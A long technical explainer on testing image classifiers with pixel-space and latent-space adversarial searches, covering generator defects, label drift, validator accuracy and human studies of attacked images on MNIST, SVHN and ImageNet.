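When someone may deliberately try to fool the classifier, a pixel-space attack is the natural first test, because an attacker can use inputs that are unlikely to occur by chance. In the two-pixel example, a step of 0.08 turns a clear positive into an error, even though no real data point lies where the step ends. Because the change is small, the tester also has good reason to trust that the label still applies. A successful attack demonstrates a weakness in the classifier, but even if a strong attack fails, a stronger one might succeed.

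Real attackers don't have to stay within a pixel limit. Networks trained on pixel attacks were only 15.5% accurate on MNIST under Xiao and colleagues' latent attack, and Song and colleagues found many human-verified errors in certified classifiers. A security test should therefore include latent or other unrestricted searches whenever the attacker can submit any recognisable image.

Latent searches may also help when the attacker can't access the classifier and must prepare the attack on a substitute. According to *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026), off-manifold changes tend to depend on peculiarities of the substitute and then fail on the real target. The paper's method suppresses such changes, for example by resizing the image, so that more of the attack carries over to the target.

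Reliability in ordinary use depends on how often the classifier fails on the inputs it actually receives. Searching along the manifold is better for this purpose because the kinds of failure it finds can occur without an attacker. Dunn and colleagues' palaces and castles are an example. A photographer can easily photograph a palace on a cloudy day, but will almost never produce the exact noise pattern of a pixel attack.

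Pixel attacks are still somewhat useful for testing reliability, because real cameras can move images slightly off the training manifold. If the camera in the two-pixel example added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to $x_2$, about 5% of the points at $x_1 = 1$ would be misclassified, so the large weight on $x_2$ would matter in ordinary use too. A tester can check for this by adding realistic noise, blur or compression, without searching for the worst case.

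Neither kind of search measures a failure rate, because both select for failures. On Kindermans and Staats' drawings, the latent attack gave an error rate of 5.2%, compared with 1.25% for ordinary drawings. Gilmer and colleagues found errors near most points of a sphere but none in 20 million random points, which implies a failure rate below about 1.5 in ten million, with 95% confidence. A rate that low may be acceptable for ordinary use but no help against an attacker. To estimate the rate, a tester needs a random sample of real, labelled inputs. The latent search can then help find rare kinds of failure that the sample missed.

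## Why generated inputs can fall outside the data distribution

Some of the failures in Xiao and colleagues' latent attack on CIFAR-10 were probably generator errors. A generative model only approximates its training data, so even a random sample from it can be unlike anything in that data. Searching for failures makes such images more common in the output.

### Images the decoder can't draw exactly

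A decoder that takes $k$ numbers can produce at most a $k$-dimensional family of images. Most real images are not exactly in this family, so the decoder can only approximate them. In a small VAE, the approximation is usually blurry. If the code doesn't determine exactly where an edge lies, the reconstruction with the smallest expected squared error averages over the possible positions, which produces a smear not found in sharp photographs.

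*A Contrastive Learning Approach for Training Variational Autoencoder Priors* (Aneja, Schwing and colleagues, 2020) measured this error by encoding and decoding celebrity faces with VAEs and comparing the results with real faces by FID, which is 0 for a perfect match. The FID was 36.0 for a small VAE and 1.0 for NVAE, a much larger VAE with 30 groups of latent variables. A larger model can therefore remove most of this error, but many test generators use small ones.

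### Codes that no real image uses

Good reconstructions don't guarantee good samples. The decoder trains only on codes that the encoder produces for real images, while a generated image usually starts from a code drawn from the prior. Researchers call the average of the encoder's distributions over the $N$ training images the aggregate posterior:

$$q(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_\phi(z|x_i)$$

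A prior hole is a region of latent space that has high probability under the prior $p(z)$ but almost none under the aggregate posterior $q(z)$. Latent codes from a hole may decode to unrealistic outputs. *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (Dutta, Amballa and colleagues, 2025) gives prior holes as one reason why VAEs generate blurry and inconsistent images.

The KL term in VAE training is supposed to prevent holes, but it penalises them only weakly. Averaged over the training images, it splits into two parts:

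$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\right] = I(x;z) + D_{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$$

Here $I(x;z)$ is the information that a code carries about its image, and only the last term penalises holes. Suppose the codes of real images leave half of the prior empty and fill the other half at twice the prior's density. The last term is then $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. Aneja and colleagues list a small MNIST VAE with a total negative log-likelihood of 84.8 nats, so a hole containing half of all random samples would add less than 1%. *D2C* (2021) similarly cuts a Gaussian into slices of equal probability and leaves half of them empty to show that large holes are compatible with small divergences. Very thin holes may be harmless, since a smooth decoder's output changes little across them.

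The table shows FIDs from Aneja and colleagues. In each row the same decoder produced all the images, so the differences come from the codes.

| Model and dataset | Codes of real images | Codes from the prior | Codes from a learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small VAE, CelebA | 36.0 | 48.1 | 41.3 |
| NVAE, CelebA | 1.0 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| NVAE, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 51.7 | 24.1 |
| NVAE, larger CelebA faces | 0.5 | 40.3 | 24.8 |

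Most of the small VAE's error is already present in its reconstructions, while nearly all of NVAE's error comes from sampling latent codes that real images don't map to.

The learned prior in the last column addresses this problem. Aneja and colleagues trained a classifier $D$ to tell codes of real images from codes drawn from the prior. For a perfect classifier, $D(z)/(1-D(z))$ equals $q(z)/p(z)$, which is the weight needed to correct the prior. To generate an image, the program draws many codes from the prior and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. With 5,000 candidates, generating one CelebA face took 10 seconds and 23 GB of memory. With five candidates, it took a third of a second, but the FID was worse, at 11.8 instead of 5.3. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes a similar method that learns to reject codes with low density under the aggregate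 posterior.

Neither method helps if a search changes the code afterwards. The tester would have to add the weight to the search objective, but the search could then exploit errors in $D$, much as it can exploit errors in a VAE score that guides it.

Diffusion models avoid prior holes almost entirely. Their fixed noising process turns every training image into standard Gaussian noise, so their aggregate posterior equals the prior by construction (*Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models*, 2024).

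### Images between classes

Suppose the only real data points are $-1$ and $1$, and a decoder is meant to map codes drawn from a standard Gaussian to these two points. If the decoder is continuous, it must also produce every value in between. If its slope never exceeds 100, getting from $-0.9$ to $0.9$ takes an interval of codes at least 0.018 wide. Near the centre of the prior, such an interval contains about 0.7% of all samples. A steeper continuous decoder would produce fewer of these in-between values, but it would still produce some.

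*Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) proves that if the data fall into separate pieces, a continuous generator with an ordinary Gaussian latent space has a positive probability of producing something outside all of them, however it was trained. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) points out that the generator can reduce this probability by leaving out some of the pieces. The generated tests then don't cover those pieces.

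*On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) extended the argument to noisy data, which have no sharp edges. It compared the regions where the real and generated densities exceed a threshold. If the latent distribution is a mixture of fewer Gaussians than the data have pieces, these regions can't match, and at some point the generated density is above the threshold while the real density is below it.

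They also showed how this misleads a search, using points on two half-moons, three spirals or two circles in the plane. They moved each test point 0.2 away from its curve, then searched the latent space for the nearest generated point, which should have been the original. Some searches ended in the gap between the half-moons. With one latent Gaussian per class, the average error fell from 0.65 to 0.15 on the half-moons, from 1.52 to 0.44 on the spirals and from 0.70 to 0.18 on the circles. This version also started a separate search on each curve, so the better generator does not account for all of the improvement.

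The theory assumes that the classes are separate. This is plausible for cats and trucks, but some handwritten digits could be either a 4 or a 9, so an image between those classes may be in-distribution even if its label is unclear. A single class can also have separate pieces, such as 7s with and without a crossbar. A conditional generator does not need to join different classes, but it may still join the pieces of a single class.

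A search through latent space often has to cross narrow gaps between classes that random samples rarely land in. Any continuous path from a latent code for a cat to one for a truck passes through the codes in between, and methods such as SINVAD and Mimicry deliberately stop near the classifier's decision boundary.

*Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), a survey, describes two remedies:

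- Train a separate model for each class or cluster. Each model then has less data to learn from, and the tester has to choose the clusters.
- Reject images for which the generator's output changes very quickly with the code. This uses a finding from *Learning disconnected manifolds* (2020) that gradients are high between pieces of the data. It requires derivatives for every image, and it may reject many of the borderline images that a boundary search is looking for.

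Diffusion models can also generate samples outside the data distribution. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) trained one on numbers from a few separate Gaussian peaks and drew 100 million samples. Some fell between neighbouring peaks, where real data have negligible probability, and their share shrank with more training data. According to *When to Lock Attention* (2026), this happens because the gradient of the log-density changes abruptly between peaks and the network learns a smoothed version of it. In such samples, the model's estimate of the finished image varies a lot during denoising. A tester could use this variation as a warning sign with little extra computation, because the model computes these estimates anyway.

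### Distance in 400 dimensions

Standard Gaussian noise added to one of SINVAD's 400-number codes has a length of about 20, the same as a typical code from the prior. The lengths of codes from the prior have a standard deviation of only about 0.7.

The noise and the code are nearly at right angles, so their sum has a length of about $\sqrt{400+400} \approx 28.3$. This is about 12 standard deviations above the usual length of a code, although most of the individual numbers still look ordinary. Two unrelated codes are also about 28.3 apart, so the noise, a step of length 20, covers about 70% of the distance to an unrelated digit.

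Unused dimensions weaken this argument. If only 20 of the 400 numbers affect the image, the code and the noise each have a length of about 4.5 in those 20 dimensions, and their sum has a length of about 6.3. That is less than three standard deviations above the usual length, which is unusual but not extreme. But the noise is still as large as the code, so it may turn the digit into a different one.

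A simple correction is to use a small noise scale $\sigma$ and shrink the result:

$$z' = \frac{z + \sigma\eta}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

where $\eta$ is standard Gaussian noise. If $z$ follows the prior, so does $z'$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise has a length of 2 instead of 20. The computation costs almost nothing, but the search needs more steps, and the guarantee holds only for random steps. Once the search keeps some candidates because they fool the classifier, the codes no longer follow the prior.

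### A search collects defects

Suppose that a generator is very good and only 1% of its images are defective. The classifier gets half of the defective images wrong but only 0.5% of the sound ones. Among 100,000 random images there are then

- 1,000 defective images, of which 500 are misclassified
- 99,000 sound images, of which 495 are misclassified

About half of all reported failures are therefore defects, even though 99% of the images are sound. In general, with a defect rate $d$ and error rates $e_d$ on defective images and $e_s$ on sound ones, the share of defects among the failures is

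$$\frac{d\,e_d}{d\,e_d + (1-d)\,e_s}$$

A better classifier makes this share larger. If the error rate on sound images falls to 0.1%, the sound failures drop from 495 to 99, and 83% of the reports are defects. Halving the defect rate would help, but a tester can't determine that rate from a high FID or a few odd samples.

This calculation assumes random sampling. A guided search can do worse, because it moves towards whatever raises the classifier's error, and that may include damage to the image. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this as reward hacking in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*. They found that when an attack optimises a diffusion model's latent noise for both similarity and misclassification, it can achieve misclassification by sacrificing similarity. Even slight changes to the latent noise can alter the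 content of the image, especially if an attack chooses them.

One remedy is to first train a small set of extra weights so that the diffusion model reproduces the original photograph even when its noise changes, and then search for a misclassification. This requires new training for every photograph, and tuning the model to one photograph makes the search less likely to find failures that look very different from it.

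### Autoencoders that can reproduce almost any image

A larger autoencoder has smaller reconstruction errors, but it also restricts the search less. A decoder that could produce every possible image would offer no protection against inputs outside the data distribution, and a latent search would be a pixel search in different coordinates.

Stable Diffusion's VAE is much closer to this extreme than a small MNIST VAE is. It compresses a 256-by-256-pixel picture into 4,096 numbers and works on photographs of nearly anything. Its main task is compression, and a separate diffusion model learns which codes belong to realistic pictures. An attack that uses only the VAE therefore doesn't use what the diffusion model learned.

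Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) built an attack of this kind in *Latent Transfer Attack*. It encodes a photograph and changes the code for 150 gradient steps to raise one network's error, averaging over random resizing and cropping. A penalty discourages pixel changes of more than 16 brightness levels out of 255, and every ten steps the attack smooths the change to the code. They then test the images on other networks. The table gives results for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with the typical pixel change calculated from the paper's reported signal-to-noise ratios.

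| Version | Attack success, average | Typical pixel change, of 255 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode and decode only | 10.2% | 13 | 34.6 |
| Latent search only | 96.8% | 26 | 122.1 |
| Latent search with smoothing | 82.0% | 18 | 85.0 |
| Full method | 89.9% | 20 | 96.9 |

The full method was better than existing attacks at fooling other networks, especially vision transformers. Shaar and colleagues also write that the VAE keeps the changes aligned with the image manifold, but their results don't support this. FID was nearly three times as high as with encoding and decoding alone, and more search steps raised both the success rate and the FID. The typical change was 20 levels, so many pixels exceeded the intended limit of 16. The changes are smoother than those of pixel attacks, but a smooth change can still produce an image unlike any photograph.

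FID exaggerates the problem to some extent. *Latent Magic* (Zheng, 2023), which attacked the same VAE earlier, points out that FID relies on features from the Inception network. An attack that fools Inception changes those features even if the picture looks much the same. Shaar and colleagues' attack fooled a version of Inception 83% of the time, so part of the increase in FID may come from these changed features.

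Their small user study doesn't have this problem. Eight people viewed one image at a time and decided whether it was original or modified. They judged 91.5% of the untouched photographs original, compared with 19.0% of those modified by the attack. The share was 19.2% for an ordinary pixel attack and 57.0% for DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model.

Some attacked images leave the distribution but keep their label. One of Zheng's shows a recognisable cat with a strange paw and no mouth.

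Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoid reconstruction errors by leaving the decoder's range altogether. They start from a photograph $x_0$ with code $z_s$, look for a new code $z$, and add only the difference between the two decoded images to the photograph:

$$x' = x_0 + g(z) - g(z_s)$$

If the code doesn't change, $x'$ is exactly the original photograph, including the detail the autoencoder would lose. This prevents failures caused by a bad reconstruction. After 5,000 queries to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the attacked images had an average structural similarity to the originals of 0.996 when any wrong label counted and 0.906 when the attack had to reach a chosen label.

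Khine and colleagues argue that the method also doubles the dimension of the search space, from $k$ to as much as $2k$, while preserving semantic meaning. Their proof gives $2k$ as an upper limit on the dimension of the set of all differences between two decoded images. But for a given photograph, $z_s$ is fixed and only $z$ can vary, so the search covers the same $k$-dimensional surface as before, shifted to pass through the photograph.

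Nothing keeps the rest of the shifted surface near real images. The lost detail, $x_0 - g(z_s)$, stays in place even if the search moves the object it belonged to. For example, if an eye moves slightly, its fine lashes may remain where they were. The method is best understood as a pixel attack with learned directions. If the change is small, there is good reason to trust the label, but the image may still be off the manifold, as with other pixel attacks.

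Khine and colleagues also used a single autoencoder trained on ImageNet to attack classifiers of places and faces. This is practical for an attacker, but it shows that the autoencoder contains little information about the tested classifier's data.

### What people notice in unrestricted attacks

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) is the largest human study of such images. It tested six attacks that alter real photographs without a limit on pixel changes, with 346 participants in total. Three change colours and three use diffusion models. The target was a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel attacks.

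Participants had to pass a colour-vision test and identify the altered image in at least five of six practice pairs. Each then rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 successful adversarial images from one attack, on a scale from $-2$ (definitely modified) to $+2$ (definitely real).

| Attack | What it changes | Success against the classifier | Mean rating, real | Mean rating, attacked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
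| SemAdv | hue and saturation | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | colours of regions | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | colours of regions | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion latent | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | samples from a diffusion model | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | diffusion latent | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible if an equivalence test showed that the average ratings of real and attacked images differed by less than 0.2. None of the six attacks passed. Even the smallest difference was more than five times that limit, so they are unlikely to have failed just because the study was too small.

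The diffusion-based attacks were not reliably better than the old and simple SemAdv. DiffAttack often left unnaturally smooth textures or damaged text in the image. ACA's images only vaguely resembled the originals and showed the main object abstractly. AdvPP's images were the most convincing, and people who saw them also became less sure about the real photographs, but they rarely fooled the classifier.

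These ratings show that each attack's outputs, as a set, have a different distribution from the real photographs in the study. If the distributions were the same, people could not consistently rate one set lower. The ratings do not show that a particular image is outside the data distribution. ImageNet contains some photographs with filters and odd colours, but Fazlija and colleagues removed real images with obvious modifications before the study. An attacked image with a red tint might therefore look modified even though ImageNet includes images like it.

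The reverse inference is no safer, since people can also rate a faint pixel attack as real. Participants didn't name the object in each picture, so the ratings are little evidence about labels. The study also left out images generated from scratch, such as those from Song and colleagues, so its results don't directly apply to searches that start from random codes.

Fazlija and colleagues chose a robust classifier so that attacks could not succeed with tiny pixel changes alone. This may have made the attacks look worse than usual, because fooling a robust classifier can require larger changes.

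They also compared the human ratings with automatic scores. The Fréchet distance, computed here with a newer network than in FID, ranked NCF best and AdvPP worst, nearly the opposite of the human ranking. They take this as evidence against such metrics, but sample size may explain much of the mismatch, because Fréchet distances tend to be larger for small samples and AdvPP had only about 240 successful images, compared with about 2,700 for NCF. GPT-4o, an older vision-language model, rated about 90% of the images from four of the attacks negatively, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. Rating one attack's images this way would cost about $5, compared with about £215 for the human study. A model can therefore detect crude changes cheaply but may miss the more convincing ones.

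### Filtering and checking failures

A tester can also filter the output. Suppose a validator rejects 90% of the defective images and 5% of the sound ones. In the earlier example, 50 defective images and about 470 failures on sound images would remain, so defective images would make up about 10% of the reports instead of half.

This works only if the validator is as accurate on failures as on ordinary samples, which is doubtful. Likelihood scores are often higher for blurred or simple images, so a VAE-based validator may accept the very defects that a VAE generator tends to produce. It may also reject the rare but genuine inputs that methods such as CIT4DNN are designed to generate. Truncation has a similar drawback, because it improves the images by making them less varied.

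Human checks avoid these shared errors. If two people look at 100 randomly chosen failures and find that 50 are defects, the true share of defects is probably between 40% and 60%. That is precise enough to decide whether the generator is usable, but it doesn't show which of the remaining failures are defects.

The strongest check is to reproduce the failure with real images, as Dunn and colleagues did to confirm their planted biases. It also takes the most work, because someone has to identify what the generated failures have in common and then find or take photographs that show it.

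## Why generated inputs can be ambiguous or lose their label

Even a generator without defects can produce a good image of the wrong digit for the test. A tester needs to know $p(x)$, how likely an image $x$ is, and, separately, $p(y|x)$, the probability of each label $y$ given that image. Among many images that looked like $x$, $p(4|x)$ would be the share that were really 4s.

Suppose a search starts from a 4 and stops when the classifier answers "9". The final image could be in-distribution in all three of these cases:

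| $p(4 \mid x)$ | $p(9 \mid x)$ | State of the label | The answer "9" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | preserved | wrong, so this is a true failure |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | ambiguous | as good as "4" |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | changed | right |

A validator that estimates $p(x)$ cannot distinguish these cases, because $p(x) = \sum_y p(x,y)$ sums over all labels. Even a perfect estimate gives no information about which label an image has.

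Published definitions use different thresholds. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) calls an image truly ambiguous if more than one class has a probability above zero, which would include the first row of the table. Stutz and colleagues require only that the original label remain the most probable. An image labelled 4, with probabilities of 0.51 for 4 and 0.49 for 9, would then count as an on-manifold adversarial example if the classifier answered "9", although no classifier could do much better on such images. A valid input needs a label that people can assign confidently, so a tester looking for true failures needs a stricter threshold, perhaps 0.9.

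Ambiguous images are rare in ordinary test data. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 MNIST test images, out of 10,000, on which a classifier's probabilities were most spread out, and found only 18 that seemed possibly ambiguous. Some of the others were unreadable, and some were clear digits that the classifier was unsure about for no good reason. A classifier's uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to whether an image is ambiguous.

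### How a search drifts from a 4 to a 9

SINVAD searches for the nearest point where the classifier's prediction changes, which can be an ambiguous digit, like the image between a 4 and a 9 that Kang and colleagues show. We can see why with a simple model, a line of latent codes from a clear 4 at $t = 0$ to a clear 9 at $t = 1$. People read a 4 up to $t = 0.4$ and a 9 from $t = 0.6$, and they disagree in between. The classifier switches from "4" to "9" at some point $b$, and a search from the 4 ends just beyond $b$.

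- If $b = 0.3$, the search finds a clear 4 that the classifier calls a 9, which is a true failure.
- If $b = 0.5$, it finds an ambiguous image.
- If $b = 0.7$, it finds a clear 9 that the classifier correctly calls a 9.

In the last case, the classifier mislabels the 9s between $t = 0.6$ and $t = 0.7$ as 4s. A search from the 4 misses these errors because the classifier gives them the same label as the seed. A search from the clear 9 at $t = 1$ would find them, so it helps to search from both classes.

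Improving the classifier makes drift more common, because more of the searches end in the ambiguous region as $b$ approaches 0.5. Riccio and Tonella cite a related finding from their earlier work that failure-inducing images were more likely to be invalid when the system under test was of high quality.

### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella measured how often this happens by comparing five test generators on MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. SINVAD uses a generative model, as does Feature Perturbations, the GAN-based method of Dunn and colleagues. DeepJanus changes the outlines of digits, so it could not run on ImageNet. For ImageNet, SINVAD used BigGAN instead of a VAE.

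Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and SVHN and 20 for ImageNet. All the digits started as 5s and all the ImageNet pictures as pizzas. Two crowdworkers judged each image, 220 in total. For digits, they chose from 0 to 9 or said that the image showed no digit. For ImageNet, they could choose the expected class, the class the network predicted, another real-world object, or no real-world object. Each survey included an easy image to check that people were paying attention.

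Riccio and Tonella discarded an image if the two people disagreed about its validity. The "judged valid" column below is a percentage of the remaining images, and "kept label" is a percentage of the valid ones. The number of true failures follows from the published counts.

| Task | Tool | Images with agreement | Judged valid | Kept label | True failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 93 of 100 | 81% | 92% | 69 |
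| MNIST | DLFuzz | 99 of 100 | 100% | 99% | 98 |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 96 of 100 | 100% | 58% | 56 |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 94 of 100 | 99% | 54% | 50 |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 96 of 100 | 100% | 93% | 89 |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 68 of 100 | 77% | 79% | 41 |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 73 of 100 | 96% | 50% | 35 |
| SVHN | SINVAD | 74 of 100 | 90% | 9% | 6 |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 75 of 100 | 81% | 46% | 28 |
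| SVHN | DeepJanus | 76 of 100 | 61% | 9% | 4 |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 20 of 20 | 90% | 94% | 17 |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 20 of 20 | 100% | 95% | 19 |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 10 of 20 | 60% | 83% | 5 |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 20 of 20 | 100% | 100% | 20 |

On MNIST, people could read every SINVAD image on which they agreed, but only 58% of these images were still 5s. On SVHN, SINVAD mostly produced readable house numbers that were no longer 5s. It had the second-highest share of valid images but tied for the lowest share of preserved labels.

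Riccio and Tonella suggest that SINVAD does worse than Feature Perturbations because it does not keep the generative model's activations within the range seen in training. This may explain the difference on SVHN and ImageNet, but on MNIST the two tools' inputs lost their labels at about the same rate.

The SVHN figures probably overstate label drift. DLFuzz makes very small changes, yet only half of its valid SVHN images kept their label. Such changes seem unlikely to have turned half of the 5s into other digits. Some of the seed photographs may have been hard to read or may have shown a neighbouring digit, but nobody labelled the unaltered seeds for comparison.

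Images kept their labels more often on ImageNet, perhaps because the classifier's boundary is further from where people would put it, so the search can stop while the picture still shows a pizza. Offering "pizza" as one of four answers may also have helped people recognise one. The samples here are very small. SINVAD's 60% is six images out of ten, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88%. The digit results are also limited because they cover only the digit 5, which resembles a 3, a 6 and an 8. Labels might be more stable for a digit that resembles fewer others.

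### How often validators agreed with people

Riccio and Tonella also gave the images to SelfOracle and to Dola and colleagues' validator. They report that the validators agreed with people 78% of the time, averaged over both validators and all three tasks. But a rule that accepted every image would have scored 88% by the same calculation, because people judged most of the images valid. The errors are more informative when separated by type:

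| Validator | Task | Valid images rejected | Invalid images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dola and colleagues | MNIST | 138 of 459 | 19 of 19 |
| Dola and colleagues | SVHN | 78 of 296 | 30 of 70 |
| Dola and colleagues | ImageNet | 0 of 64 | 6 of 6 |
| SelfOracle | MNIST | 60 of 459 | 19 of 19 |
| SelfOracle | SVHN | 47 of 296 | 41 of 70 |
| SelfOracle | ImageNet | 0 of 64 | 6 of 6 |

(The published tables conflict on DLFuzz's MNIST images. One has SelfOracle accepting 85% of them and the other has it rejecting none of the 99 with agreement, so the figure of 60 may be too low.)

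The 29 images that SelfOracle correctly rejected were all DeepJanus images for SVHN, and it rejected nearly all images of that kind, whether or not people could read them. People judged 65 of the other tools' images invalid. SelfOracle accepted all of them, while Dola and colleagues' validator rejected ten.

Most of the valid images that the validators rejected were the MNIST digits on grey backgrounds and the SVHN outlines mentioned earlier. Of the 19 invalid MNIST images they accepted, 18 came from DeepXplore, whose lighting change turned some digits almost completely white or black. Plain images like these tend to score well.

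On ImageNet, the VAEs had learned so many edges, colours and textures that they could reconstruct almost any picture, including SINVAD's meaningless patchworks. For the same reason, the celebrity faces used as examples of invalid inputs scored much like real ImageNet photographs, so no threshold separated the two sets well.

Neither validator checks the label. Both accepted all 100 of SINVAD's SVHN images, but only six of them were confirmed as true failures. Riccio and Tonella recommend training validators on slightly noisy images and adding information from people about what the images mean.

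Later studies have started to measure validity and label preservation separately. *XMutant* (2025) uses SelfOracle on misclassified MNIST images but also asks people which digit they see. An image is valid if they see any digit, and its label is preserved only if they see the intended one. To reduce human work, *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) trains a validator on several measures that compare images, then improves it through active learning, in which the program selects more images for people to label.

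### Remedies for label drift

A generator trained on one class at a time seems like a natural solution, and Stutz and colleagues rely on one. But it controls $p(x|y)$, the distribution of images within a class, while the test depends on $p(y|x)$. With equally common classes,

$$p(4|x) = \frac{p(x|4)}{\sum_{y} p(x|y)}$$

Suppose an image is unusual but possible for a 4, and three times as likely for a 9. A perfect generator of 4s will sometimes produce it, even though, if 4s and 9s are equally common, there is only a 25% chance that it is a 4. A random sample would contain few such images, but a search for images that the classifier labels "9" selects them. Class-specific generators therefore make label changes less likely but don't prevent them. In Maryam and colleagues' benchmark, many images from conditional generators also lost their intended labels.

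Smaller steps reduce how far the search overshoots the classifier's boundary, but they don't move the boundary. If $b = 0.5$, a search with large steps might return a clear 9, while one with tiny steps might return an ambiguous image. Neither is a true failure. Limiting the total distance from the seed is more useful because it stops the search before it reaches the other class, but the right limit varies from seed to seed.

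No simple distance measure can solve the problem, and the reason is also theoretical. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) considers a distance under which every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone who had such a distance could classify a new image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour, so constructing it is as hard as classification itself. This applies to distances between latent codes as well as between pixels.

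Human labelling addresses the problem directly. Labellers should say which class they see, not just whether the image is valid, and they need a way to express doubt. Weissl and colleagues let labellers answer "Unsure" and report the share of these answers separately from label preservation and realism.

Two labelers per image are too few to detect ambiguity reliably. If half of all people would read an image as a 4 and half as a 9, two random people will both say "4" a quarter of the time, and the image will pass as a clear 4. If five people must all agree, this happens only 3% of the time.

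### When a small pixel change alters the label

Pixel-space attacks avoid most of these problems, since a small enough change keeps the label. But the usual limits are not always small enough. For a given image, the largest safe change is anything below

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : x + \Delta \text{ clearly shows another class}\}$$

If the limit $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the permitted region includes images with a different true label. A classifier that gives the same answer throughout the region is wrong on those images. Tramèr and colleagues study these failures, in which a change to the image alters the true label but not the model's answer, and call them invariance-based adversarial examples. In the 4-and-9 example, these are the 9s between 0.6 and 0.7 that the classifier still classifies as 4s.

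To create such images for MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues took a digit and looked for the most similar training image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations. They then used the difference between the two images to change the original within the pixel limit. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

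Forty people labelled the results, which were mixed with ordinary digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on the same new label.

| Permitted change | Automatic method | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| a small number of pixels, by any amount (median 25) | 55% | – |
| every pixel, by at most 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| every pixel, by at most 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A limit of 0.3 is common in MNIST experiments, including those of Stutz and colleagues, and it evidently does not guarantee the label.

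A correct proof of robustness can guarantee that a classifier's answer will not change, even where it should. One network had a proven accuracy of at least 87% on the test set under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

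Networks trained to resist larger pixel changes agreed with people less often on these images. When changing only a few pixels made people see a new digit, an ordinary network agreed with them 80% of the time, compared with 27% to 58% for five robust networks. With a limit of 0.3, however, even the ordinary network agreed with people on only a third of the relabelled images.

A search that rewards a changed prediction can't find these failures. To find them, a tester has to change what the image shows and check whether the prediction changes to match, which requires people or a reliable way of changing the label.

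Ordinary pixel attacks can also produce images with a new label, especially against robust classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested a very robust CIFAR-10 network with a standard set of attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 also labelled these images, and the study classed 727 of them as invalid because too few of the four could recognise the original class. In 39% of the 727, most of the human judges chose the same wrong class as the network, so the attack had apparently made a picture of that class. This fits the 4-and-9 example, since an attack has to change what the picture shows once a classifier has few errors near its seeds. However, the study is small and the judges were not independent.

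### Using ambiguous images as tests

Ambiguous images can be useful if the tester doesn't treat them as failures. For example, the tester can use them to check where a classifier puts its boundary. Weiss and colleagues point out that the boundary between two classes should pass through the images that are ambiguous between them. If it passes elsewhere, the classifier misclassifies all the clear images between the boundary and the ambiguous region. Adding those clear images to the training set should improve the classifier, but adding the ambiguous ones may not help.

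Another use is to test whether a system recognises its own uncertainty. Some systems include a supervisor, a program that flags inputs on which the classifier is likely to be wrong. To test supervisors on ambiguity, Weiss and colleagues needed images that are ambiguous in themselves, not just confusing to one network. Their generator, AmbiGuess, therefore doesn't use the classifier under test:

1. Choose two classes and train an autoencoder on images of only those classes, so that codes between them can't decode to a third class.
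2. During training, push the codes of the two classes into separate clusters, for example around $(-3, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$.
3. Sample codes from the gap between the clusters, more often where a small step changes the image a lot, so that the images are varied.
4. Use a discriminator, a network trained along with the autoencoder, to estimate how well each code $z$ fits each class, and convert the two scores into probabilities that sum to 1.
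5. For the test set, keep the image only if the two probabilities differ by at most 0.25.

The result is an image with a probabilistic label, such as 55% for the digit 3 and 45% for the digit 8. Weiss and colleagues produced 10,000 test images and 20,000 training images for each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

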